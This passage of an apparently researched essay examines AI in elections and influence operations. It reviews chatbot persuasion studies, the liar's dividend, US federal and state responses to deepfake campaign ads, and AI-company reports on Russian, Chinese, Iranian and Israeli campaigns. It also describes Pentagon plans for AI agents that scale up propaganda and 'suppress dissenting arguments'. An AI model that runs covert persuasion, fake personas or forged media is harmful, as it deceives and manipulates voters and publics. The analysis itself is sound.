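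The experiments may understate the effect in other respects. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, prompt and training would shift the views of initial opponents by 26.5 points, though nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be false.

### What voters hold against AI

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The researchers varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

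On seven-point scales, Americans rated outreach by AI 0.58 points less acceptable than outreach by a human, and British participants rated it 0.55 points less acceptable. They also rated the organisation behind it lower, by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain. Openly trying to persuade made outreach less acceptable by a similar amount. The researchers had expected AI outreach that openly tried to persuade to incur a penalty larger than the sum of the two, but the combined penalty was smaller than the sum in Britain and about equal to it in the United States.

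AI use made no measurable difference to whether people said they would take part. Average willingness was already below the middle of the scale, so there may have been little room for it to fall. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch observe that a campaign that tracks only response rates could miss the damage to its reputation. Their participants judged a description of a campaign they disagreed with, so the penalty may be smaller among a party's own supporters.

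Voters can penalize a party for using chatbots only if they know about it, so this penalty depends on disclosure. Labels don't seem to make the message less persuasive. Participants in both December 2025 studies knew they were talking to an AI, and the chatbots still shifted their views. A party that uses chatbots without saying so therefore has a reason to oppose a disclosure rule even if it is fully confident in its arguments, because the label would make voters think less of the party.

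*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) found no sign that voters punish parties for using AI deceptively. In a representative survey of 1,199 Americans in April 2024, about 72 per cent were worried by deepfakes that attack an opponent, and 68 per cent thought they violated campaign norms. In an experiment, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents were told that candidates of one of the two main parties had used AI deceptively. The accused party's supporters agreed that this broke the norms, but neither they, its opponents nor independents rated the party lower than a control group did. Further tests ruled out any substantial change in these ratings.

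This seems to conflict with the penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found. The likely explanation is that their study described an unnamed campaign, while most Americans have firm opinions of the Democrats and Republicans that more bad news won't shift. If so, a new party or an unknown candidate has more to lose. The experiment also measured opinions of parties, not candidates, so individual candidates might still lose votes. In a country with several parties, disappointed voters can move to a similar party instead of having to forgive their own or vote for its main opponent.

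Voters reacted to deceptive uses of AI by turning against the technology rather than the party responsible. In another experiment, with 1,985 people, support for a complete halt to AI development was 38 per cent among those who read about deceptive campaign uses and 29 per cent in the control group. Among Democrats in the larger experiment, support for a halt rose whichever party was responsible for the deception. A party that deceives voters with AI may therefore keep its popularity while increasing public support for regulation. Jungherr and colleagues don't expect that support alone to produce laws, and they cite American gun control as an issue where strong public concern coexists with inaction.

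### The liar's dividend

Politicians can benefit from deepfakes without making any, because they can dismiss real recordings as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. In *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (2024), Goldstein and Lohn describe an Indian politician who insisted in 2023 that embarrassing recordings of him were AI-generated, although research teams agreed that at least one was authentic. They add that a supporter can make the claim instead, which protects the candidate if someone disproves it.

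*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Some participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, and others watched the video. In most of the experiments the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

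Against written reports, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) for the appeal to uncertainty and by 0.21 for blaming opponents. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed to the politician. Claiming a report was fake worked better than apologising, though a fact-check could cancel the gain.

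The claims failed against video in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. So the lie worked reliably only against written stories, which politicians could deny long before AI. Against those stories, the lie did at least as well as a plain denial, so mentioning misinformation may have added little.

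The video result may already be out of date. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent less than two years later. Generated video has also improved a great deal since, which should make a false denial easier to believe. Schiff and colleagues didn't test audio on its own, which was the format in the Indian case.

Goldstein and Lohn recommend cameras that attach a tamper-proof signature to each picture or video they record, so that people can prove a recording is genuine. A law requiring such signatures would hurt a politician who hopes to disown a future recording. The evidence so far suggests that such denials help politicians somewhat against a newspaper report, but not much against a video.

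### What a campaign manager should believe

A campaign manager who had read these studies would probably use chatbots, because they are cheap and more persuasive than humans in text. She would use them mostly in the last weeks, when the effect has less time to fade, and put more effort into getting people to reply than into tailoring the messages. She would expect to win hundreds or thousands of votes, enough to decide a close race but rarely more. She would prefer that voters not know about the chatbots, but if she worked for a major American party, she wouldn't expect them to abandon the party over a deepfake.

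If we cut both parties' gains in the invented example to a tenth and keep the 0.6-point loss for selective enforcement, the selective rule is never worthwhile. A party that expects to win still does best with no rule, but its advantage is at most 0.05 points. That is too small to explain a long fight against regulation, and even a little public pressure could outweigh it.

But a party acts on how effective it thinks the tools are, and it may greatly overestimate them. A campaign happens only once, so nobody sees how it would have gone without the chatbot. Companies that sell the software have reason to exaggerate, and a winning team will tend to credit whatever it used. Research can encourage the same belief, because a ten-point shift makes a better headline than its later fading. Schiff and colleagues infer that politicians find false "fake news" claims beneficial, whatever their measured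 effect, because their use is growing. A manager who believes the tools bring a two-point gain will resist a rule just as firmly whether or not the gain is real, and so will one who fears that the other side would break the rule.

The experiments therefore can't show whether a party left the tools unregulated out of self-interest. Better evidence would be how useful the party's staff thought the tools were when the bill came up.

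## United States: AI-made campaign advertisements without a federal rule

American campaigns spent well over $100 million on AI-made advertisements before the midterm elections of November 2026. No federal law specifically covers them. Since 2023, two federal agencies and a Senate committee have considered rules for these advertisements. The votes are on record, so one can see who opposed a rule and what they stood to gain at the time.

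### The petition and the refusal

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Because it needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a penalty or adopt a rule, either party's three commissioners can block any of these actions by voting together.

In May 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission to apply a 1970s law to deepfakes. The law bars candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate. Congress passed it after Richard Nixon's operatives sent voters forged letters on a rival's stationery. Public Citizen argued that a candidate who makes a fake video of an opponent talking does much the same thing, because the video presents the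 words as the opponent's own. It wanted a rule confirming that the law covers deliberately deceptive AI content.

In June 2023 the commissioners split three to three on whether to ask for public comments on the petition, with the Republicans against. Allen Dickerson, one of the Republicans, argued that the commission had no authority in the matter. The petition also had a technical defect, since it didn't name the regulation to be changed. Public Citizen corrected that and filed again in July. In August all six commissioners voted to take comments, which did not commit them to making a rule.

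A year later Sean Cooksey, the Republican chairman, proposed closing the petition and leaving the matter to Congress. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a rule and instead adopted an "interpretive rule", a statement of how it reads existing law. Under this reading, the ban on misrepresentation applies regardless of technology, so a candidate who poses as a rival breaks it whether they use a cloned voice or a forged letter. The commission did not require campaigns to label AI-made content. It also left to individual cases whether a fake video of an opponent counts as posing as that opponent when the sponsor's name is on the screen.

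Two facts count against the explanation that Republicans were protecting a tool that helped their party. First, the refusal needed four votes and there were only three Republicans, so at least one Democrat must have accepted it. Second, AI-made advertisements were rare. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on them in the whole 2024 campaign, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The Republican National Committee had released an AI-made video attacking President Biden a month before the petition, so the party knew what the technology could do, but anyone who voted in 2024 to protect a future advantage would have been guessing.

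### A commission that cannot vote

From May 2025 the Federal Election Commission could not have enforced a rule even if it had written one. Cooksey left early in President Trump's second term to work for the vice-president, and Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. Dickerson's resignation then left three members, one short of a quorum. Five months later Trey Trainor, a Republican, resigned to run for Congress (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The two remaining members, both Democrats, could publish spending reports but could not hold a meeting, issue an advisory opinion or approve an enforcement action. Open enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, and roughly a third are close to the five-year limit after which the commission can no longer seek civil penalties.

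Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026. The Republican-controlled Senate did not act on the nominations until after the midterms, which the Democrats won. Its Rules Committee held a hearing in mid-November and approved both nominees on a party-line vote on 1 December, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December. The commission still had two members and no quorum that day, but confirmation looked likely, as Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release of the same date from the advocacy group Issue One, describes the quorum as restored, but the group issued it before the vote.

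Confirmation would give the commission four members. It needs four votes to act, so every decision would have to be unanimous, and either pair could block a case about a deepfake.

The two remaining commissioners could not act without a quorum, so their inaction was not forbearance. If the missing quorum was a choice, it was made by the president and the Senate majority, who had the power to fill the seats and took 19 months to reach a vote. Some of the pressure to hurry came from their own side. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that ten former Republican commissioners, including Dickerson and Trainor, wrote to the Senate's Republican leader in November 2026 to warn that the incoming Democratic majority could block the nominees "indefinitely". They pointed out that the four-vote structure protects a party from biased enforcement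 only when there are four commissioners to vote. This is close to Ginsburg's insurance argument, since a party about to lose the Senate came to want a working regulator that included two of its own members.

The loss of the quorum does little to explain the lack of rules on AI, though. It came seven months after the refusal and froze all campaign finance enforcement, including cases against Democrats, so AI-made advertisements are very unlikely to have been the reason for it. It did guarantee that, for almost the entire midterm campaign, no federal campaign regulator would test the 2024 interpretive rule on a real advertisement.

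### The other federal routes

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, tried a narrower approach. In July 2024, its Democratic majority proposed that television and radio stations ask each political advertiser whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content, announce the answer on air and record it in their public files. The two Republican members dissented. Cooksey had already objected that the FCC was intruding on the election commission's authority. The FCC has no such power over online advertising, so identical footage would have carried a notice on television but not on YouTube. The FCC never adopted the proposal, and Brendan Carr, one of the dissenters, became chairman in January 2025.

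The FCC had moved quickly a few months earlier. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks the FCC ruled unanimously that existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI-cloned voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The agency could act on a deepfake when an old statute clearly covered the conduct and Republicans agreed that it did.

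In Congress, the most ambitious bill is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican Josh Hawley and other senators from both parties introduced in September 2023. It would ban anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made audio or video of a federal candidate in order to influence an election, with exceptions for satire and news. A companion bill would require labels. In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved both bills by nine votes to two. Klobuchar then asked the Senate to pass them by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats, and Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected. The Democrats controlled the Senate's timetable that year but never scheduled an ordinary vote. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced the ban in 2025, and it has not become law.

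In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2. Since the act defines a convincing digital forgery of a real person, legislators can't credibly argue that deepfakes in campaign advertisements are too hard to define. They are on firmer ground when they argue that the Constitution protects sexual images of private people much less than speech about candidates, which is correct.

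Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened some states' broadband money. The order does not mention election deepfakes, either as a target or among the subjects it proposes to leave to the states, such as child safety. It might still affect state deepfake laws, because it objects to laws that compel companies developing or deploying AI to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and a hostile lawyer could describe a labelling law for campaign advertisements that way. However, an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the states' deepfake laws were still on the books that autumn. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

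### What campaigns did in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) began counting AI-made advertisements in the spring and updated its figures twice before the election.

| Count published | Advertisements found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
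| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

By October Republican sponsors accounted for 88 per cent of the money. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that total for the whole campaign, with 90 per cent of the advertisements coming from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credits an article by Poynter, a journalism institute, and doesn't say who did the counting. The total is described as "more than 3,000 times" the 2024 amount, which fits the Wesleyan baseline of under $50,000, so it probably continues the Wesleyan series.

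The project warns each time that its figures are an undercount. Its researchers identify AI-made advertisements from labels, news reports and the judgement of their own coders, who look for tell-tale images. That last method often depends on small flaws. Texas Tribune (2026) reporters identified a video of Wesley Hunt, a Republican candidate, in a polling place as AI-made partly from blurred signs, an oddly folded flag and footage that looked too polished. A competent editor can remove such traces, so the advertisements missing from the count are likely to be the better-made ones and those with no label.

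This also affects how to read the fall in the share of labelled advertisements, from 48 per cent in May to 27 per cent in September. In May the coders had barely started, so the list leaned heavily on advertisements that were labelled or had made the news. By September the project was also identifying unlabelled ones by eye. Some of the drop must come from that change, and the September figure is the better guide to what campaigns did. In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 69 per cent of the total but 78 per cent of the spending, by the Wesleyan Media Project's estimate.

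The totals include advertisements that are not deceptive, because an advertisement counts if a campaign used AI for any part of it, such as a shot of two people shaking hands that would once have come from a stock library. Nobody has published a figure for deepfakes of opponents alone. The $19.7 million in May was only about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had by then spent on races for Congress and governor.

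Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, explained the large Republican lead to Rogelberg by saying that Republican voters are readier to accept AI because Trump and other party leaders promote it. Campaigns of both parties worry about offending their own base, but Republican campaigns have less reason to. If this is the explanation, rather than Republican strategists valuing deception more, the gap should close by itself if Democratic voters grow used to AI. A survey by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association found limits on both sides, with 95 per cent of likely voters saying it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

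### The Talarico deepfake

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, was circulating a realistic video in which James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appeared to read out his own old posts from X. The fact-checker PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the clips of him reading them were fake. The video had a small "AI-generated" label, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). In October 2025 the committee had made a similar deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, speaking a sentence he had given to a reporter.

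The committee can answer the complaint that the video is fake by pointing out that Talarico wrote every word. But he never gave the performance it shows, in which he seems to have picked out the posts himself and reads them to the camera, apparently still pleased with them. A viewer who misses the label will think that he recently stood by all of them. Printing the posts on the screen would have been accurate, though probably less engaging.

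Hardly any of the rules in force or under discussion would have stopped the video. The federal ban on misrepresentation covers candidates and people working for them, so it applies to a party committee only when the committee acts as a candidate's agent. Public Citizen's proposed rule relied on the same ban and probably would not have covered the video either. The FCC proposal asked for disclosure, and the video already had a label of sorts. Texas makes it a crime to publish a deepfake within 30 days of an election with intent to influence the result, but the video came out in March, more than seven months before the vote. Only the Klobuchar–Hawley bill, which applies to everybody and at any time, might have covered it, and a court would then have had to decide whether a small label makes a video no longer deceptive.

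In the autumn, the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee, went further with an advertisement in which an AI-made Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue about God and gender. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, describes Paxton as mixing Talarico's real statements with inaccurate ones. Because the sponsor was a candidate and some of the words were false, the commission could have used this sort of case to show what its interpretive rule meant, but it had only two members at the time.

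State laws elsewhere had some effect, at least on labels. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, counts four states that prohibit some political deepfakes and 27 more that require disclosure. In Georgia, which does not require disclosure, a group allied with Senate Republicans ran deepfakes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, without any notice that they were made with AI. In Michigan, which does, another group's advertisement showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed at a board game with a "Death to America" card. It carried the required notice, both written and spoken, but the law did not soften its content.

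### The case for leaving it alone

The Republican commissioners had a good argument that the commission lacked the authority for a broad rule. The statute forbids posing as someone who speaks for another candidate, but it does not forbid lying about what that candidate said. A deepfake that carries its sponsor's name is arguably the second kind of lie, which Congress has never given the commission power to regulate. The commission had itself been asking Congress for years to extend the provision beyond candidates and their agents, which suggests it did not consider its existing powers ample. In June 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A broad rule adopted three months later would have invited a lawsuit that the commission might well have lost.

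None of this binds Congress, which can change the statute, but a new law would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices refused to treat false speech as unprotected. Federal appeals courts then struck down Minnesota's and Ohio's laws against false statements in campaigns, in 2014 and 2016. Their reasons apply fairly directly to deepfakes. Such laws put officials in charge of deciding what is true during an election. Campaigns file complaints to get publicity, and the ruling comes after the vote. The person lied about is also usually a politician who can respond publicly.

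The leading test comes from California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice describes herself as a diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such content should be illegal, and in September he signed several bills. One prohibited the malicious distribution of materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and required parody to carry a label in type as large as the largest on the screen. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of that law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. That month he also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such content, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability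 for what their users post.

California's governor saw a joke about an ally and within two months signed a law against it. The case gives strong support to people who think governments use "misinformation" as a pretext for silencing critics. That danger is real, and a legislator who had watched the case could oppose a federal ban in good faith.

Free speech explains fairly well why there is no federal ban, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of a federal labeling rule, because the case doesn't support opposition to labels. When Mendez first blocked the law, he let stand a requirement that deceptive audio-only recordings carry a spoken disclosure. Kohls's suit didn't challenge a third California law, signed the same day, that makes political committees label their AI-made advertisements. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of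 the nine justices upheld the requirement that political advertisements identify who is behind them. A rule that required a line of ordinary type would be much easier to defend in court than a ban. Labels have their own problems. A notice about an AI-made handshake tells voters nothing useful, and if voters think less of any campaign that admits to using AI, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found with chatbots, labels would hurt campaigns that use it harmlessly too. Legislators could deal with that by requiring labels only on realistic depictions of real people.

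The remaining argument is that the danger was oversold. In 2023 and 2024 many people predicted that deepfakes would swing the presidential election. PolitiFact concluded afterwards that AI had played no outsized part in spreading misinformation, and that most of the misleading material used old methods such as deceptively edited real footage. Some of the most prominent AI controversies it lists were false claims that real material was AI-made, including Trump's claims about a montage of his gaffes and a photograph of a crowd of Harris supporters. A commissioner who said in September 2024 that there wasn't yet enough evidence to justify a rule was right.

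By the autumn of 2026, that argument had become weaker on the quantity of AI-made advertisements but was still reasonable on their effect. Spending had risen more than three-thousandfold, but nobody has shown that the advertisements changed votes. The party that bought about nine-tenths of them lost both houses of Congress. This proves little, because midterms usually go against the president's party and the advertisements might have limited its losses. Still, the result is somewhat odd if the advertisements were effective enough to be worth breaking norms to keep.

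### How partisan was it?

Republican-led states have been among the most active in regulating election deepfakes. Texas passed the first criminal ban on them in 2019. Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Utah, Mississippi and Alabama all passed laws in 2024, under Republican governors and legislatures. Florida passed its law under Governor Ron DeSantis, whose presidential campaign had circulated fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known Covid adviser, the year before. These laws are hard to explain if the party as a whole had decided to protect AI-made attacks. One explanation is that state politicians fear deepfakes in their own primaries, where the attacker is another Republican. Walker notes that in Louisiana's 2026 Republican Senate primary, an AI-made advertisement depicted one candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places.

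Democrats use the tools too. Newsom's press office regularly posted AI-made images and videos mocking Trump while the governor's own laws were in court. Most viewers would recognise these as jokes, which sets them apart from the Talarico video, but the California statute failed to make that distinction. The consultant behind the fake Biden call had been working for a Democratic challenger, who disowned the call. Democratic sponsors paid for roughly 26 of the advertisements in the October count, about one in eight.

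At the federal level, opposition to regulation has been more lopsidedly Republican. Republicans cast the three votes against taking comments in 2023 and both dissents at the FCC, and a Republican made the objection in the Senate, though Hawley and a few others disagreed with their party. All this happened by the summer of 2024, when AI-made advertising barely existed, so the party took its position before it had an advantage to protect. The position also matches what Republican officials had long said about regulating political speech of any kind. In 2025 and 2026, the party gained a large lead in using the tools while holding the presidency, both houses of Congress and the chair of the FCC, and it did not reconsider. The advantage makes the position easier to keep, but outsiders can't tell how much it explains why the party has kept it.

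Texas comes closest to a case in which one person had both the motive and the power to block a rule. In 2025 Dade Phelan, a Republican and former speaker of the state House, sponsored a bill to require disclosure of altered images, audio and video in political advertisements, after opponents had sent voters a doctored picture of him embracing the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The House passed the bill, but it died in the state Senate, where the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, presides and appoints the committees. In 2026 Patrick's re-election campaign ran AI-made advertisements that showed his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September under the 2019 law, arguing that its 30-day period should be counted back from the start of early voting. The campaign took the advertisements down and called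 them obvious parody. It is unclear whether Patrick had anything to do with the death of Phelan's bill, since the Texas Senate lets hundreds of House bills die in every session.

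## State influence operations abroad: the United States military

In the dispute over campaign advertisements, party politicians stood to gain from having no rule. Armed forces and intelligence services also use AI manipulation tools, mostly on people in other countries. The American military has run covert influence campaigns under presidents of both parties. Until 2025, other federal agencies worked to expose such campaigns by Russia, China and Iran.

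### How common these campaigns are

Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard of Oxford University led a yearly count of the countries where a government agency or political party organised the manipulation of social media. They found 28 in 2017, 48 in 2018, 70 in 2019 and 81 in 2020. The counts relied heavily on news reports, so some of the growth probably came from reporters paying more attention. Most of these governments and parties targeted their own citizens. By 2019 Facebook and Twitter had publicly accused only seven states of running campaigns abroad, including Russia, China and Iran. The United States was not one of the seven, although fake accounts linked to its military were already active.

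Since 2024, AI companies have provided another kind of evidence, because they can read what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI's first report on influence operations covered two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and STOIC, an Israeli company. None reached many people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*.

OpenAI and Anthropic grade these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 to measure how far a campaign has spread beyond the accounts that started it. The scale runs from category 1, where a campaign stays on one platform and among its own accounts, to category 6. In category 4, mainstream media have carried the campaign's material. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that most of the campaigns OpenAI tracks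 score 1 or 2. The table lists some that scored higher, drawn from Johnson's article, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Operation | What the operators did | Sign of an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian "Rybar" network | Wrote batches of comments for accounts on X and Telegram | One post had over 150,000 views, another from the same batch 57 | 3 (OpenAI) |
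| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Disguised official bulletins as independent voices | Friendly channels on an Iranian messaging app carried the material | 3 (Anthropic) |
| Operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Ran about 300 fake influencers and wrote testimony for others to give at the UN | Unconfirmed | 3 (Anthropic) |
| Russian articles on Africa | Invented a scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin" | African news sites published the articles | 4 (OpenAI) |
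| Iranian articles on the war with the United States | Invented at least seven journalists | About a dozen outlets ran almost 100 articles, which drew few comments | 4 (OpenAI) |
| Russian think tank in Latin America | Forged audio and placed stories in the press | Fact-checks and government denials | 5 (OpenAI) |

In the Rybar case the AI's writing seems to have made little difference. A single prompt produced seven posts, and six accounts on X each published one. The account with the most-viewed post had over 600,000 followers and the one with the least-viewed had 827, so OpenAI attributed the gap in views to follower numbers.

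The largest effort OpenAI described was Chinese. It banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had been using ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, though an official writing for superiors may exaggerate. In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. By the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI's investigators found that none of its videos on YouTube had more than four views and that the most popular of its memes on the art site Pixiv had 108.

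View counts are a poor measure of the rest of that programme, which aimed to wear down individual dissidents, because this kind of harassment works even if only the victim sees it. Operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. They also claimed to have provoked another critic into angry replies and then reported the replies to X by the thousand until the platform restricted his account.

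The Russian operation with the highest rating, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, relied on people more than most operations did. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, supposedly a Latin American think tank. Local employees wrote most of the center's original material, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators spread a forged recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which shows that officials were worried about the recording but not how many people believed it.

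Israel's government appears to run such campaigns too. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their rulers. On 23 June 2025, while Israeli aircraft were reportedly still bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one of these accounts posted an AI-made video of the strike, and several international news outlets republished it as real. Half an hour after the video was posted, the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. The researchers concluded from the timing that the operators had known of the attack beforehand. They judged that an Israeli agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, was most likely responsible. One call to go to the prison got 46,000 views, but the others got almost none, and the campaign failed to bring out a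 crowd.

The companies' reports leave out a good deal. An AI company sees only what people do with its own products, and the Chinese operators also ran DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, on their own machines. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes no American operations. Most of what the public knows about American operations comes from academics and journalists.

### What the American military has done

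In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, published a study of well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the study, discusses it in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026). The accounts had AI-generated profile photographs and promoted sham news outlets to people in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some spread wild rumours, including one that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Hardly anyone responded to the accounts.

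A month later the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy, had ordered military commands to review their online influence work. According to DiResta, the worry was that fake personas could damage American credibility even when their posts were true.

In June 2024 Reuters revealed the most harmful campaign to come to light, which had already ended. During the pandemic the military had secretly attacked China's Covid vaccine on social media, mainly in the Philippines, using accounts that posed as local people. The posts called the Sinovac vaccine fake, though the World Health Organization described it as safe and effective. Commanders feared that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*. Nobody has established how many people the posts put off vaccination. The campaign didn't need a language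 model, but it shows how badly the incentives can go wrong, because Filipinos bore the medical risk and they cannot vote out an American president or complain to a member of Congress.

The Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's elite units and much of its propaganda work, wants to use AI to do more of that work. In 2025 The Intercept obtained a list of technologies the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. One entry was for teams of AI agents, each with its own role, to "increase the scale of influence operations". The software would collect posts from the internet, analyse them and reply in line with the command's objectives. It would "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material to cite in friendly messages. It would also examine the profiles and networks of people trying to discredit those messages, then write replies aimed at them personally.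 Before running a campaign, planners would test it on simulated copies of whole societies.

The document is a wish list, and the command may never get the tools it describes. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, said that the command's AI tools require human oversight and decision-making and that its operations do not target the American public. Human oversight is in tension with the document's reason for the purchase, which is that the internet moves too fast for military personnel to keep up. Someone could still approve each campaign, but requiring a person to approve each reply would bring back the delay the command wants to remove.

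Meanwhile, contractors had found that paying to reach people was simpler. DiResta traced seven news sites, which publish in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Spanish, Russian and Korean, to a group of foreign-language sites that the command started around 2008. Congress nominally stopped funding those sites in 2014, but they continued under new names. Earlier versions named Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, as their sponsor. The newest state only that the US government funds them, and their social media profiles had no such notice.

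The sites' main X accounts had few followers but more than 67 million views in total. Entorno Diario, aimed at Latin America, received over 56 million of them on 227 posts, or about 247,000 per post. Its English account posted similar stories 135 times and got 2,426 views in total. DiResta infers that somebody paid for the extra views, because she found no network of fake accounts or sympathetic influencers that could have produced them. X has no full public archive of advertisements that could confirm this. Google does have one, and it lists General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor for the 2008 sites, as the advertiser for all seven sites. DiResta cautions that this doesn't prove who controls their content.

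Entorno Diario mostly published accurate information. DiResta recovered 553 of its articles, of which about 70 per cent mentioned China and none seemed to show Chinese involvement in the region favourably. She checked 42 that had run on X and found one major factual error. The slant came from how the editors selected and combined facts. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to one farther away.

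Some readers noticed something odd. Twenty-four people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check Entorno Diario's claims, and one person asked in Spanish who was paying to advertise a post. But DiResta found only one user, across all the sites, who correctly identified the American government as the source of the money. In the replies she read, Grok checked each claim and often found it roughly accurate, but never identified the funder. It is unknown whether the 67 million views changed anyone's mind. A view on X can last only a moment, whereas chatbots have shifted opinions in long conversations.

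### What American law forbids and allows

The law mainly protects Americans. Congress has barred the defence department from spending money on propaganda inside the United States unless a statute specifically allows it. Another statute forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

US law is permissive about military influence operations aimed at foreigners. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress affirmed that the military may conduct clandestine operations in "the information environment" to defend the country, its allies and its interests. The act does not require what the military tells foreigners to be true. It also classes these operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the rule that the president must approve covert action in a written finding. Instead, the Pentagon briefs the defence committees of Congress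 every quarter.

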